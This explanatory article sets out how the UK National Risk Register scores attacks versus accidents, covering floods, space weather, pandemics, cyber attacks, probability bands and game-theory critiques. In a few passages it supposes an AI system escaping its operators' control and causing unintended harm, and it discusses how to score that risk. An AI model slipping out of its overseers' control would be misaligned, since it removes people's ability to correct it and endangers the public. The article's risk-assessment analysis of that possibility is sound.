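# How national risk registers score attacks and accidents, and where AI loss of control fits

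## What a national risk register is and why it separates attacks from accidents

A national risk register is a government's list of the worst emergencies its country may plausibly face, with estimates of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Emergency planners, utilities and local authorities use it to decide what to prepare for. Many governments separate harms that somebody would cause on purpose, such as a bombing or a cyber attack, from those that come from nature, disease, accident or breakdown. The United Kingdom, which has published a register since 2008, makes this distinction explicitly and estimates likelihood differently for the two kinds of risk.

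The UK's 2023 risk register covers a failure of the national power grid twice, once as an accident and once as an attack. In the Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, an online entry filed under accidents and system failures, the system that carries electricity across Great Britain stops working, causing other critical services to fail. Britain has never had a nationwide blackout, though other countries have had similar ones. In the Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack*, filed under terrorism, someone causes the same blackout by encrypting, stealing or destroying data or by disrupting the systems that run the grid. Homes and hospitals would lose power either way, but officials assessed the likelihood of the accident over five years and of the attack over two, using different kinds of evidence.

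Storms and bombs are easy to sort into accidents and attacks. An AI system that has escaped its operators' control is harder to classify, because it could do great harm that no person intended.

### The secret assessment and the public register

The UK keeps two versions of its list of national risks. The National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) is the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas, and the National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), each risk is assigned to a lead department, the one with day-to-day responsibility for the issue or sector. That department assesses the risk's likelihood and impact and leads the planning for it. The Cabinet Office, the ministry that coordinates the rest of government, oversees the system through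 its COBR Directorate, a unit formed in 2025 that handles both long-term preparation and crisis response. In its July 2025 action plan, the government said it plans for every risk in the NSRA through the lead departments.

The UK government wrote the *National Risk Register* (2023) for emergency planners, charities, firms that run critical infrastructure, and academics who might challenge the assessments. These readers have a professional need for it, and few ordinary citizens read it. Local resilience forums, of which England has 38, are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. They can also use the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). Each forum draws up a community risk register for its own area, so national judgements about risks such as flooding or fuel supply shape what a particular county rehearses.

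Neither document covers every danger. The NRR contains *acute risks*, which are discrete events that may call for an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. *Chronic risks* are continuing problems that wear down the economy, security or way of life over years. The government now assesses these separately in its Chronic Risks Analysis. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists climate change, antimicrobial resistance and the evolving impact of AI as examples of chronic risks. At each update, departments must still give evidence of how chronic risks contribute to acute ones.

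A *non-malicious risk* comes from nature, disease, accident or system failure, while a *malicious risk* is harm that a person, group or state would cause on purpose. British officials often call the first a *hazard* and the second a *threat*, but they use these terms less strictly.

### How a risk gets an entry

The fullest account of how risks enter the assessment is an older set of instructions to officials, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published among its evidence. The instructions predate some changes in method and the removal of chronic risks from the NSRA, but the main steps match those in later public documents.

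A department or agency that wants a new entry writes a case for it, citing the original sources. The case might rest on an emergency abroad, new research, or a change in what an attacker wants or can do. A cross-government steering group then considers whether the scenario would have consequences that no existing entry covers, whether it is much more likely than entries with similar consequences, and where it would probably fall on the matrix, which plots likelihood against impact.

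To qualify, a scenario had to meet the legal definition of a civil emergency or otherwise pose a serious threat to national security, and the harm had to be large enough to challenge central government. It also had to be credible. Officials could show this with evidence that the event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. For attacks only, they could instead use credible evidence that potential perpetrators had the intent and capability, and that the country was vulnerable to what they might do, without giving a number. Officials therefore treated attacks differently from accidents when selecting scenarios, before scoring them.

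Officials put proposals that did not make the list under review. Some described risks that would do too little damage or were too improbable, and others resembled a more likely risk already on the list. A proposal could also fail because its description was too specific to assess or because there was too little evidence. A danger without a track record can therefore be left off the list even if it is large.

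Once a risk is included, the department writes its *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely versions. Officials score this scenario so that they do not compare a mild form of one risk with a severe form of another. For river flooding, the 2026 scenario is a flood lasting two weeks in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. For a pandemic, it is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill. The scenario is a standard for planning and does not describe the most likely course of events.

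Each scenario has to represent a range of related events, so if planners define it too narrowly, their plans will be too narrow as well. Before Covid-19, British planners based their pandemic scenario on an influenza-like illness, assuming that a plan for influenza would largely work for other diseases that spread through the air. After the pandemic, the UK government replaced it with a more general scenario, and the Cabinet Office says the planning now covers all five routes of transmission.

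The department fills in its estimates of likelihood and impact, and outside experts challenge them. The older instructions named ten groups for this, including a Security Expert Group, a Cyber Expert Group and a Natural Hazards Partnership. Today each panel has an independent chair. Members come from government, industry, charities, universities and local bodies, and their job is to point out uncertainty, add missing information and catch inconsistent scores. Finally, the Cabinet Office plots the risk on the matrix and decides how much of the entry to publish.

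### From the first register to the 2026 edition

The government published the first NRR in 2008 and worked on a two-year cycle. For the first fifteen years, the public editions were only loosely tied to the classified assessment and did not share its structure and content. Readers outside government could see which risks worried ministers, but not much of how officials had assessed them.

Covid-19 led to criticism of that arrangement. In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the method behind the 2019 NSRA. That December the Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, published its own inquiry. Its summary, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, called the government's approach to assessing and managing risk "centralised and opaque".

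The government responded to part of that complaint with the 2023 edition. For the first time, officials based the public register directly on the NSRA, using the full assessment they had finished in autumn 2022 with some 25,000 pieces of data. The register covered 89 risks and included the worst-case scenarios. Mary Jones, the Cabinet Office's head of resilience, explained in the department's *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023) that a government that wants the whole of society to prepare has to share more information with the public.

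In the same edition, officials removed chronic risks, including serious and organised crime, which had been in the 2020 register. They also began assessing non-malicious risks over five years instead of two, saying they could assess these with confidence further ahead, but kept the two-year period for malicious risks. This part of the split between attacks and accidents is therefore quite recent.

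The UK government then replaced the NSRA's two-year cycle with what officials call a dynamic assessment, in which departments revisit risks more often as circumstances change. The change came with the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), published that January.

The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared on 14 July 2026 and has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. The linked scenarios appear to be variants of risks already on the list, in the way that coastal, river and surface-water flooding share a number and differ by a letter. Seven risks were new, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026). They include malicious risks, such as interference in the democratic process and a cyber attack on water infrastructure, and non-malicious ones, such as "digital resilience failure".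 Officials added the latter after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, which began with the security firm CrowdStrike. They removed the disruption of Russian gas supplies because the UK now relies on them less.

The government has become more open about national risks, but the Lords National Resilience Committee concluded in *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (November 2026) that ministers still do not communicate them openly or consistently enough.

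### Why officials divide risks by intent

The main reason to separate attacks from accidents is that officials need different evidence to judge how likely they are. A department can estimate how often a river will flood a city from records and models of past floods. Records are a much weaker guide to a kind of attack that nobody has yet carried out, because its likelihood depends on the attackers' intent and capability and on the target's vulnerability. Officials therefore assess those three factors, and much of the information they use comes from the intelligence agencies.

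Attackers also adapt to defences. A stronger lock on one substation may send a saboteur to another, whereas a higher flood wall has no effect on next winter's rain. The UK government says it judges malicious risks over only two years because they "can change much more quickly". In evidence to a House of Commons committee, Chris Few, who worked on cyber risk at the energy regulator Ofgem and at the network company National Grid, pointed out that cyber attacks are not independent events, since one advanced attack may be followed by many more (*Evidence to ESNZ Parliamentary Committee meeting of 3 June 2026*, Few, 2026). A method that assumes the same independent odds each year would miss this.

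However, intent is only a rough guide to how fast a risk changes. *Building resilience*, the public report that grew out of the Royal Academy of Engineering's review, includes the principle that the timetable for reassessing a risk should depend on how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society. By that test, an accidental failure in a fast-changing digital system has more in common with a cyber attack than with an earthquake, although the register groups it with the earthquake. More frequent updates since 2025 ease the problem, but the five-year and two-year periods still depend only on intent.

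Secrecy also separates attacks from accidents, because a detailed account of how an attack could bring down the grid might help someone attempt it, a risk that a snowfall estimate doesn't carry. In the 2023 edition, the UK government plotted most risks individually but merged the most sensitive into themed groups and showed only each group's average position. The groups on that matrix all cover attacks, whether on public places, transport or infrastructure, or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of them includes the cyber attack on the electricity grid, so readers can see where officials place an accidental blackout but not where they place a deliberate one. The government also withholds some details to protect commercial confidentiality, so secrecy is not limited to attacks.

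Ownership is the weakest practical reason for separating attacks from accidents, because lead departments follow subject and sector, and a single sector can face both. Few, for example, looks to the energy department to state how large a loss from cyber attack the country will accept, and the same department has good reason to worry about the grid failing by itself. Attacks do, however, bring in security officials and expert groups who have no part in assessing a drought.

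Once an emergency has begun, its cause matters much less. The government plans for *common consequences*, its term for effects that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and it keeps stockpiles and response teams that it can use whatever the cause. For the same reason, the older instructions told officials to avoid several scenarios with very similar consequences. The electricity entries go against that advice. Keeping them separate makes sense for estimating likelihood and for prevention, since better maintenance may avert a breakdown but do little against a determined intruder. It matters less for the response, since a hospital needs a working generator in either case.

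A risk is malicious if a person or state intends harm, and officials look for evidence of that person or state. All other risks are non-malicious. In 2023 these included volcanic eruptions, the insolvency of firms that supply public services, and the accidental release of a pathogen from a laboratory. The register's headings do not always match this division. The 2023 edition listed a "malicious drone incident" among the accidents and systems failures.

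## How the likelihood of natural hazards and accidents is scored

To score a natural hazard or an accident, officials choose a scenario, estimate the chance that it will happen at least once in the next five years, and convert that percentage into a *likelihood score* from 1 to 5. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), departments base the estimate on data, modelling and expert analysis. The mix varies widely because some hazards have long records and others have none.

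### From scenario to score

The score applies only to the scenario as written. For floods, officials score a severe urban flood, their worst-case scenario, which is much rarer than the river floods that happen somewhere in Britain most winters. For storms, the UK government combined the effects of two real storms, in October 1987 and January 1990, into a scenario set on a single working day with gusts above 85 miles an hour. A milder storm scenario might get a higher likelihood score and a lower impact score, even though the actual risk from storms would be the same.

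The department then gathers evidence. The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which uses the same method, gives a fuller list of what counts as evidence. It comes from the UK Health Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the public from infectious disease and other health hazards. The agency's analysts scored the likelihood of 22 health risks over five years on the same scale. They looked at precedents in Britain and abroad, consulted experts, used models where they could project a change in the risk, and considered vaccines, tests or funded plans that might reduce it. Where appropriate, they converted a judgement into a percentage using British intelligence analysts' standard scale.

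The table below lists the bands. The last column converts each chance into an average interval between events, assuming the odds are the same every year.

| Likelihood score | Chance of at least one occurrence in five years | Average interval between events |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | over 2,500 years |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | about 500 to 2,500 years |
| 3 | 1–5% | about 98 to 500 years |
| 4 | 5–25% | about 18 to 98 years |
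| 5 | over 25% | under 18 years |

Each step up the scale multiplies the chance by about five, so both very rare and fairly common events fit on one chart. The Cabinet Office explains that the top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely. The bottom band used to start at 1 in 100,000 a year but now has no minimum, according to *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026).

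Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening in any one year. The chance of a year without it is 99%, and the chance of five such years in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself five times, or 0.951. The chance of at least one flood is the remainder:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049, or 4.9%

A flood with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 4.9% chance of happening at least once in five years. This scores 3, just below the 5% border with a score of 4. Adding 1% five times would give 5%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the cases in which the flood comes twice.

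The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that a flood in one year does not affect the chance of one in the next. Climate change undermines the first assumption. If the yearly chance were 1.1%, the five-year chance would be 5.4% and the score would be 4.

Flooding suits the method better than most risks. Hydrologists have long records of rainfall and river levels, and the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, estimates that 6.3 million properties are in areas at risk, a figure that could reach 8 million by mid-century. In 2026 officials gave coastal, river and surface-water flooding a 3 for likelihood. They also had to make assumptions about what people would do. The 2025 coastal scenario, for instance, assumes that the agency keeps maintaining its sea defences and issues severe warnings at least a day ahead. If it let a sea wall decay, a storm surge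 that the wall now holds back could cause a disaster, and estimates based on past floods would be too low.

### Severe space weather

Eruptions on the Sun can disturb power grids, satellites and radio. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, scores this risk with advice from a group of space scientists. Their scenario, according to *The UK's resilience to severe space weather* (2026) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, is one to two weeks of extreme solar activity, with at least one storm about as strong as the Carrington event of September 1859. That storm, the largest on record, reportedly caused telegraph machines to shock their operators and start small fires. The government put the chance of the scenario at 5–25% in 2025, a score of 4, and kept that score in 2026. Officials therefore consider it more likely than the severe floods, although Britain has far more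 experience of flooding.

A single event is weak evidence of frequency. One Carrington event in the 167 years since 1859 implies a chance of about 3% over five years, which would score 3. But a standard 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from under 0.1% to about 15%, so this record alone is compatible with any score from 1 to 4.

Scientists therefore look for related evidence. A smaller storm in March 1989 left six million people in Canada without power for nine hours. In July 2012 a storm comparable to the Carrington event missed the Earth, but it is still evidence of how often the Sun produces such storms. Tree rings and ice cores hold traces of very severe radiation storms going back thousands of years.

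Researchers use *extreme value theory* to estimate storms larger than any that modern instruments have measured. This branch of statistics fits a curve to the largest readings in a record and extends it to rarer ones. For the power grid, Hapgood and colleagues draw on a 2011 analysis by Thomson and colleagues, who used magnetic readings from northern Europe between 1982 and 2010 to estimate the size of a once-in-100-years storm, a period more than three times as long as their record. Kappenman's earlier estimate, published in 2006, is based on a single measurement from a Swedish railway circuit in May 1921.

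Better data or methods can change such estimates considerably. British Antarctic Survey researchers report in *Radiation Belt Modeller* that the 1-in-100-year level of high-energy electrons in the high orbit many communications satellites use is seven times larger than previous estimates.

Hapgood and colleagues concentrate on 1-in-100-year storms. These have a 4.9% chance of occurring over five years, the same as the flood in the example, and would score 3. The official score is 4, but the gap is small, since one storm every 97 years would be enough for a 4. Officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions and outside events, and show the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's dot on the matrix.

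How often solar storms occur also differs from how often they cause harm. The storm of May 2024 was the largest since 2003, yet its effects were minor. Since 2003, National Grid has required new transformers to withstand solar storms better, while the country has come to rely more on satellites. A storm like the one in 1859 would do quite different damage today, so the Sun's past behaviour can help in scoring likelihood but is a poor guide to impact.

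### A pandemic from an unknown pathogen

In 2026 the UK government gave a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "Disease X", a likelihood score of 4, although there are no past outbreaks of such a disease to count. In the 2023 entry, the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, officials assumed that half the population would fall ill, and that 4% of those with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. With about 33.5 million people ill, that comes to 1.34 million hospital patients and up to 840,000 deaths.

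Officials can estimate the likelihood of a pandemic from how often past ones occurred, even if the next pathogen is new. The UK Health Security Agency counts four influenza pandemics in the last 100 years. At that rate, the chance of another within five years is about 18%. The count leaves out Covid-19 and the influenza of 1918 to 1920, both of which the agency describes as catastrophic. Counting only those two, over the 108 years since 1918, gives a five-year chance of about 9%. Both rough figures fall in the band for a score of 4.

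Neither count matches the scenario exactly. Officials assume an *unmitigated* pandemic, which neither public caution nor government action slows. People and governments would respond, as they did in 2020, so the likelihood score is closer to the chance that a sufficiently dangerous pathogen emerges than to the chance of 840,000 deaths. In its separate coronavirus scenario, the health agency assumes countermeasures, including a vaccine after about three months, and 100,000 deaths in the first year.

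The agency decided against scoring Disease X. Its analysts expect such a disease to resemble one of their existing scenarios, but they did not think the method "appropriate for an entirely hypothetical threat". The national register does score a pandemic with an unknown cause, but its approach is fairly close to the agency's. Experts advising the government considered a respiratory pathogen the most likely cause of the next pandemic because of the pandemics since 1900, and officials built the 2023 scenario on that judgement, so they were scoring a familiar kind of disaster. A pathogen unlike any earlier one would be a problem for both assessments.

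The agency's entry for avian influenza shows how analysts can assess a risk with only a partial historical record. The H5N1 virus already exists, and Britain had one confirmed human case of avian influenza in 2025. For each risk, analysts list the *drivers* that shape it, such as public behaviour or health technology, and then make assumptions about how those drivers could produce a severe outcome. In the avian influenza scenario, the virus spreads from poultry to farm workers and then between people, causing 2,000 cases and 500 deaths in six months. Specialists can examine each step separately, even though the whole sequence has never happened in Britain.

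### The influenza scenario and the Covid-19 Inquiry

Before Covid-19, officials were much more specific about the disease. An older assessment sheet in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's published evidence (2024) is headed "Pandemic Influenza". In its first report, in July 2024, the Inquiry criticised this reliance on a single influenza scenario.

The criticism concerns the choice of scenario more than the arithmetic, because even an accurate likelihood score for influenza could not make up for gaps in preparing for other diseases. Officials had long ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but they had expected plans for influenza to work for other respiratory diseases too. Some preparations depend on the disease. Britain stockpiles antiviral drugs for influenza, for example, and they may not work against a different virus.

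Officials had begun to change the scenario before the Inquiry reported. A later sheet in the evidence of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes a pandemic with an "unassumed transmission route", and the same phrase appears in the 2023 register. But that public entry was muddled, because officials called the pandemic respiratory while claiming to assume no route of transmission. Elsewhere they described the scenario as based on an influenza-like illness. They did add variations for a coronavirus, an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. Influenza still has an influence, as the health agency adapted the register's general pandemic scenario for its own influenza entry.

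After the Inquiry's report, ministers accepted that the country had not been as prepared as it should have been. In the 2025 register, the government cited its use of multiple and varied scenarios as an example of applying the lessons of Covid-19. The Cabinet Office said in the action plan that followed its resilience review that updates now happen several times a year and that there are eight standing expert panels. An independent panel also examines how emergencies affect vulnerable people. The minister Jarvis (2026) added in *National Security*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

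More frequent updates and outside challenge should make errors easier to catch, but planners can still give one scenario too much weight. In its current pandemic strategy, the UK government acknowledges that no two pandemics are identical, but the only worst case it cites from the register is the one with 840,000 deaths. In March 2026, the National Audit Office recommended that officials test their space-weather plans against several scenarios as well as the worst case, and noted that past reviews had warned against treating the worst case as a prediction.

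### Scoring without a record

To estimate the likelihood of an event that has never happened, officials need either to count similar events or to use a model that breaks the event into steps they can estimate separately. For accidents, the similar events often include some from abroad. For example, officials used the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal to update the entry for a national blackout.

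Officials also need to decide when to start counting, which is difficult for new technology. For the new "digital resilience failure" entry, counting one outage like that of July 2024 in 20 years gives a 23% chance over five years and a score of 4, while counting one in 10 years gives 41% and a score of 5. Officials chose 4, but they can't determine the right score from the count alone, because the systems and the world's dependence on them have changed so much over either period.

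The causes of the earlier events must also still operate. Past pandemics are a reasonable guide to future ones partly because most new infections still come from animals and people still carry them across borders. If the causes have changed, even a long record can be misleading, and officials need a model of how the new conditions affect the likelihood.

Officials have to rely on expert judgement alone when they have neither a family of comparable events nor a tested model, as may be the case for loss of control of an AI system. They can still score the likelihood, but should attach low confidence to the score. In the UK Health Security Agency's charts, an arrow showing low confidence crosses two boundaries between likelihood bands, and the typical chances at its two ends differ by a factor of about 25.

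## How the likelihood of a deliberate attack is scored

To score the likelihood of a deliberate attack, officials judge whether anyone intends to carry it out, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. They combine the three judgements into one percentage, the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once in the next two years. They then convert the percentage into a score on the same 1-to-5 scale they use for floods and accidents.

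Officials deliberately chose a shared scale. For the 2019 NSRA they combined two assessments, partly to compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly, according to a document that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published. The comparison only works if a 5% chance means the same thing for a cyber attack as for a storm.

### Intent, capability and vulnerability

One example is the cyber attack on water infrastructure, which officials added to the UK's register in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a scenario in which an attacker breaks into a water company's operational technology, the computers that run its physical equipment, and installs destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its equipment, and recovery could take several months.

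To judge *intent*, officials would ask whether any state, criminal gang or other group wants to disrupt British water supplies and would accept the consequences. *Capability* covers the attackers' skills, money and access, including their knowledge of water companies' control systems. *Vulnerability* is how exposed those systems are and how well the company could cope, for instance by running its pumps by hand. Officials put the chance of this attack at 5–25%, a score of 4. The UK government says it added the entry because of reported cyber attacks on the water sector.

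Vulnerability is fairly easy to measure, because a water company, for example, can hire people to try to break into its systems. Capability is harder to observe, but attackers usually need time to build it, and they reveal some of it when they attack other countries. Intent is the hardest to judge, because a hostile government can change its mind in days and has good reason to hide the change. Officials also designed this input for people, groups and states, and it is unclear how they would score it for an AI system acting on its own.

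A single development can affect both the capability and vulnerability inputs. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the country faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Richard Horne, the agency's head, said attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale, as Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Those weaknesses already existed, so officials could record the change as greater capability. But a company with old software is also in more danger than before, so they could record it as greater vulnerability. If they raise both inputs, they may count the same change twice. Experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation, so officials also have to decide how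 far to raise the inputs before any harm appears.

### Combining the three judgements

The Cabinet Office explains that officials balance intent against capability and vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage, but it gives no rule for doing so. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) repeats the description without a rule, and the short guide to the 2026 edition does not include one either.

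The score can depend on the rule used to combine the inputs. Suppose officials rate intent at 0.5, capability at 0.2 and vulnerability at 0.4, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the three gives 4%, a score of 3. Taking the lowest gives 20%, a score of 4, and taking the average gives 37%, a score of 5.

Multiplication is the easiest of these methods to defend, because an attack needs all three. If nobody wants to attack, the product is zero, as it should be, whereas the average of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 is still 20%. But officials may not use a formula. A panel could discuss the three inputs and then agree on a percentage, which would fit the published description equally well.

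Without the rule or the inputs, outsiders can't tell why a score has changed. In 2025 officials lowered the likelihood score for conventional (physical rather than cyber) attacks on infrastructure from 4 to 3 without publishing a reason. Attackers may have lost interest, operators may have improved their security, or officials may have received better intelligence. The change in likelihood could also be small, since a fall from 5.5% to 4.5% is enough to lower the score from 4 to 3. And because the score is an average over several attack scenarios, it could reflect a change in only one of them.

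### The probability yardstick

Officials express the likelihood of attacks using the *probability yardstick*, a standard set of terms that British intelligence analysts use so that readers know roughly what "unlikely" or "probable" means. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains the yardstick.

The table compares the ranges in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) with the ranges and scores in the 2025 register.

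| Term | Range for intelligence analysts | Range in the register | Likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | 0–5% | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | 5–25% | 4 |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | 25–35% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% | 40–50% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | 55–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | about 80–90% | 80–90% | 5 |
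| Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% | 95–100% | 5 |

The intelligence guidance leaves gaps between the percentage ranges for its terms, so no term covers a 7% chance of an attack, for example. Officials widened "highly unlikely" to 5–25%, which closes the gaps on either side of it and matches the band for a score of 4. They also renamed "realistic possibility" as "realistic probability", which doesn't affect the scores.

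The yardstick is too coarse at the bottom of the register's scale. A "remote chance" could mean 0.1%, which scores 1, or 4%, which is 40 times as likely and scores 3. Officials therefore need a more precise estimate than the term provides, and they have not explained publicly how they get one. This matters most for attacks that are very unlikely but could kill many people, because the yardstick describes them all as a "remote chance".

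The top of the scale has the opposite problem, because five different terms share a score of 5. In 2026 officials scored terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places 5. Readers know that officials put the chance above 25% over two years, but not whether they consider such an attack unlikely or almost certain. This matters less for most planning, because hospitals and police forces would prepare for a major terrorist attack in either case.

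Intelligence analysts express likelihood in words partly because most of their judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. When officials convert those words into percentages and then into scores, they bring back some of that false precision. The five wide bands reduce this problem, except for estimates near the border between two bands.

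Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low, using criteria similar to those used for the register's own confidence ratings. They explain what remains uncertain and, where possible, what would increase their confidence. Under the UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts should also distinguish judgements based on available information from those based only on assumptions. For an attack that nobody has yet attempted, the judgement of intent may be largely an assumption.

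A term from the yardstick is informative only if the event is clearly defined. Martin reports that the NCSC used "highly likely", or about 80–90%, in its forecast about AI-powered malware. Officials had given the cyber attack on water infrastructure only 5–25%. The two judgements are compatible because the register's figure covers one severe scenario, and attackers could use AI-powered malware many times without causing a months-long water crisis.

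### When intent and capability go together

If officials do multiply the three inputs, they can get the wrong answer even when each input is correct. Take the earlier figures of 0.5 for intent, 0.2 for capability and 0.4 for vulnerability:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04, or 4%

Now suppose that these are averages over two kinds of attacker. Half of the groups that might attack are determined and skilled, with intent of 0.9 and capability of 0.35. The other half are neither, with intent of 0.1 and capability of 0.05. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.2. But for a group picked at random, the chance of a successful attack is:

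½ × (0.9 × 0.35 × 0.4) + ½ × (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4) = 0.064, or 6.4%

The score rises from 3 to 4, although the average inputs are the same. Almost all of the danger comes from the groups that are both determined and skilled, and an official who averages before multiplying overlooks them.

Using averages can also overstate the chance of an attack. Some states could do great damage but have strong reasons not to, while some terrorists want to do great damage but can't. If the groups with intent of 0.9 have capability of only 0.05, and those with intent of 0.1 have capability of 0.35, the averages are again 0.5 and 0.2, but the chance falls to 1.6%.

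Officials can avoid the error by making each input depend on the one before it: how likely a group is to try, how likely a group *that tries* is to be capable, and how likely a capable group that tries is to succeed. In the first mixture of groups, those that try are mostly the skilled ones, so the second figure is 0.32 instead of 0.2, and multiplying gives the correct 6.4%. Officials could also score each kind of attacker separately and combine the results. The register has separate entries for international and Northern Ireland related terrorism, but it lists many other attacks by target, such as gas or fuel supply, and one such entry may cover both criminals and hostile states.

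The number of attackers also matters, because officials are estimating the chance that the scenario happens at least once, whoever causes it. If one skilled and one unskilled group act independently, the chance of at least one success is about 13%. With three of each, it is 34%, which scores 5. Officials who consider only the intent and capability of a typical attacker would miss this. A technology that lets many more people attempt an attack could raise the likelihood even if it didn't help the best attackers.

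### The dispute over intelligent attackers

Risk analysts, mostly in the United States, have argued for years about whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to attacks. Much of the debate is about the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence", in which threat is the chance that somebody attacks. Riedman (2026), in *New risk assessment model*, calls the formula standard across the security and emergency management industry, although he thinks there is a better method. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, has used measures of all three to assess risk for its homeland security grants. The British likelihood score covers threat, which it divides into intent and capability, and vulnerability. Officials score consequences separately as impact.

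Such a method does not have to be very precise to be useful for a national register. Officials need to place a scenario in the right band for the country as a whole, but they do not need to predict which substation a saboteur will choose. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *National Security Risk Assessment Methodology Review* explains that they use the scenarios mainly to work out how much harm an emergency would do and, from that, what they should prepare for.

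Louis Anthony Cox set out several objections to the formula in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (2008). One is that people who multiply the three terms ignore correlations between them, as in the example above. This can move a register's score by a whole band, but officials can fix it without giving up probabilities.

Cox also objected that analysts can't simply add up risks they have estimated separately. British officials don't add their scores, but they do average the scores of attacks that they plot as a group. The UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) already grouped some attacks. Suppose a group contains three attacks, each with a 4% chance. The chance of at least one is 4% if a single campaign would involve all three or none, 11.5% if they are independent, and 12% if an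 attacker would carry out no more than one. The average score is 3 in every case, but the chance of at least one attack would score 4 in the second and third. Readers who take the group's position as the chance of at least one attack will therefore often underestimate it.

Cox also objects that risk scores are a poor guide to spending. Two attacks may have the same likelihood and impact, but one might be cheap to prevent and the other almost impossible. This is correct, but it applies equally to floods. A government deciding where to spend its next million pounds needs to know how much each measure would reduce the risk, which no likelihood score can show.

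His deeper objection is that the threat term, the chance of an attack on a target, depends on how well the target is protected, which may in turn depend on the assessment. If analysts estimate a 10% chance of an attack on an airport, they may be assuming today's guards or the guards the airport will hire after reading the estimate. Officials can reduce this ambiguity by stating which defences they assume, as they did in the coastal flood scenario, where they assumed that the Environment Agency would maintain its sea walls.

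Gerald Brown and Cox added in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011) that attackers can research their options before acting and may know things the defenders do not. For example, if one of two power stations has a serious security flaw and the government's experts consider each equally likely to have it, they might reasonably assign each station half of the risk, given what they know. An attacker who has scouted both stations knows which one is weak and will choose it. If the experts divide the guards according to their own probabilities, they may send guards to the wrong station.

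Because attackers adapt, an assessment can also become wrong once officials act on it. If a government identifies electricity as the most likely target and strengthens it, a hostile group may target water instead, and the score for water is then too low. Keeping the register secret helps only a little, since attackers can still see new fences and guards.

This objection matters less for a national register than for a plan to guard particular sites. If a saboteur moves from one substation to another, the attack still falls under the same entry, and the national likelihood may barely change. Switching from electricity to water does affect the scores, so officials need to revise related entries together.

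### Game theory and its limits

Cox proposed that defenders model how attackers choose instead of assigning fixed probabilities to their choices. In such a model, the defender chooses its protections expecting the attacker to observe them and pick the most damaging option left.

Suppose an attack on a power station would cause £100 million of damage and an attack on a waterworks £60 million. The government has one security team, which would reduce the damage by 80% at whichever site it guards. If the team guards the waterworks, the attacker hits the power station and causes £100 million of damage. If it guards the power station, the attacker hits the waterworks and causes £60 million. The government should therefore guard the power station and expect an attack on the waterworks. An analyst who considered only the damage each site would suffer without protection would have predicted an attack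 on the power station.

The government can do better still by choosing at random which site to protect each day. If it places the team at the power station on about 69% of days and at the waterworks on the rest, an attacker who knows these odds but not the day's choice can expect to cause only £45 million of damage at either site. In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this idea to vary their checkpoints and dog patrols.

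These models are well suited to placing guards, but a register also needs an estimate of *whether* an attack will happen in the next two years. In the example, the attacker always attacks, so the model only helps to predict *where*. Defenders also have to specify what the attacker values, what it can do and what it knows. Officials are already uncertain about attackers' intent and capability, and a model that assumes the wrong goals can produce a precise but misleading answer.

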